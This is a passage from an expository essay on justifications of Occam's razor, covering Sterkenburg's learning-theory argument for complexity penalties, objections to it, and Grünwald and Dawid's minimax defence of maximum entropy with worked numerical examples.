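The theorem also doesn't yet cover noisy data, and Kelly and Mayo-Wilson describe extending it as an aim for later work. With noisy data, a preference for simplicity may conflict with accurate estimation. Leeb and Pötscher proved that estimators which find every true zero in the limit have a worst-case scaled risk that grows without bound. Someone who wants a small squared error therefore can't use this defence of simplicity without further argument.

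### An argument from learning theory

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a penalty on complexity when the goal is prediction. The problem is to learn a classifier, such as a rule that decides whether an underwater photograph shows a sea bass. With m labelled examples, the theory limits the gap between the error rate on the examples and the true error rate, for every classifier in a class at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most a constant times

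√((V − log δ)/m).

Here V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future cases, the limit holds whatever that distribution is, so it is a worst-case guarantee.

For a very rich class, V is infinite and there is no such guarantee. But we can often divide a rich class into a sequence of smaller classes, each with a finite V, and give each a weight w, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Structural risk minimisation then selects the classifier with the smallest value of

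error rate on the examples + constant × √((V − log w − log δ)/m).

The second term is a penalty that rises with V. Sterkenburg argues that one should want guarantees of this kind, and that getting them for a rich class requires trading fit for simplicity. The argument does not assume that the best classifier is simple.

The philosopher John Norton objects to arguments of this type because he thinks simplicity only stands in for background facts, so an ordering of the classes is good only if it matches the subject matter. Bargagli Stoffi and co-workers make a related point by showing that the penalty improves the bound in a "simple world" but worsens it in a "complex world".

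Sterkenburg replies that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. The example is a nested sequence of a hundred classes with V running from 1 to 100, equal weights and δ = 0.05. The following ratios divide the error term with the penalty by the error term for choosing from the largest class without one:

| V of the smallest class that contains the best classifier | Ratio |
|---|---|
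| 1 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

If the ordering is unhelpful, the bound is only 2 per cent worse. Sterkenburg concedes that this is little comfort if the original bound was too weak to be useful. But the user sees which class the method selected. If it is an early class, the error rate on the examples is a good guide to the true error rate, so the user can tell whether the classifier is good. If it is a late class, the user has reason to choose a different sequence.

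This is a good argument for penalising the richness of a class, but it doesn't justify every common preference for simple hypotheses. A class that contains only a few extremely wiggly curves has a small V, while the class of sine curves sin(αx) has an infinite V even though α is its only parameter. The theory also doesn't single out the usual ordering of polynomials by degree. Minimising the error on the examples alone can't provide such guarantees when V is infinite, but Sterkenburg acknowledges that there is no proof that every method that provides them must use a penalty. Cross-validation might be an exception.

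Kelly and Mayo-Wilson object to relying on predictive accuracy at all. The number of ashtrays may predict cancer rates well, but it could be a terrible guide to the effect of banning ashtrays. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* treats related results in learning theory as a pragmatic basis for algorithms rather than an epistemic justification of Ockham's razor. Sterkenburg accepts that the argument has pragmatic elements but maintains that accurate prediction is an epistemic goal. Extremely rich classes sometimes predict well without any regularisation, a finding the paper leaves for later work.

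### Maximum entropy

The entropy of a distribution p, −Σp(x) log p(x), is large when the probability is spread evenly. The maximum entropy principle recommends the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with what we know. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that this choice is minimax under logarithmic loss and trace the result to Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

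Suppose an exam question is worth 0, 1 or 2 marks, and we know only that the average mark is 1.5. The maximum entropy distribution assigns these marks probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. The logarithmic loss of this forecast is 2.15 for a mark of 0, 1.32 for a mark of 1 and 0.48 for a mark of 2. These losses fall in equal steps, so the expected loss depends only on the average mark. The expected loss is 0.90 whether half the pupils get 1 and half get 2, or a quarter get 0 and the rest get 2. A forecast with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.75 in the first case but 1.27 in the second.

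No forecast has a worst case below 0.90, because if the maximum entropy distribution is the true one, any other forecast has a higher expected loss. The same argument from averages proves estimators minimax. Under mild conditions, the proof works whenever the known facts are averages. The solution then has a simple formula with one parameter for each known average, without assuming that the true distribution is simple. For the ten schools, if we know only that ‖θ‖² averages 10, the maximum entropy prior is the Gaussian that matches a quadratic penalty of strength 1.

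Grünwald and Dawid extend the result to other losses by replacing entropy with the lowest expected loss achievable under each distribution. They say they neither advocate nor criticise the principle, and warn that minimax methods have problems of their own. One is a conflict with Bayesian updating. A referee said their generalisation had spread this conflict "to a new level of abstraction and generality".

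The exam question shows the conflict. Before we know the average mark, maximum entropy gives each mark a probability of 1/3. Once we learn the average mark, the probability of a mark of 1 falls, unless the average mark is exactly 1, in which case it stays the same. A Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities that the evidence might lead to, so a Bayesian could start with 1/3 only if they were certain that the average mark was 1.

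For continuous quantities, the answer also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose we know only that the side of a square is between 0 and 1 metre. Maximum entropy over lengths gives a probability of one half that the side is below half a metre. Maximum entropy over areas gives the same event, an area below a quarter of a square metre, a probability of one quarter. The user has to choose a scale before the worst case is defined, and this choice affects the answer as much as the bound affects a ridge penalty.
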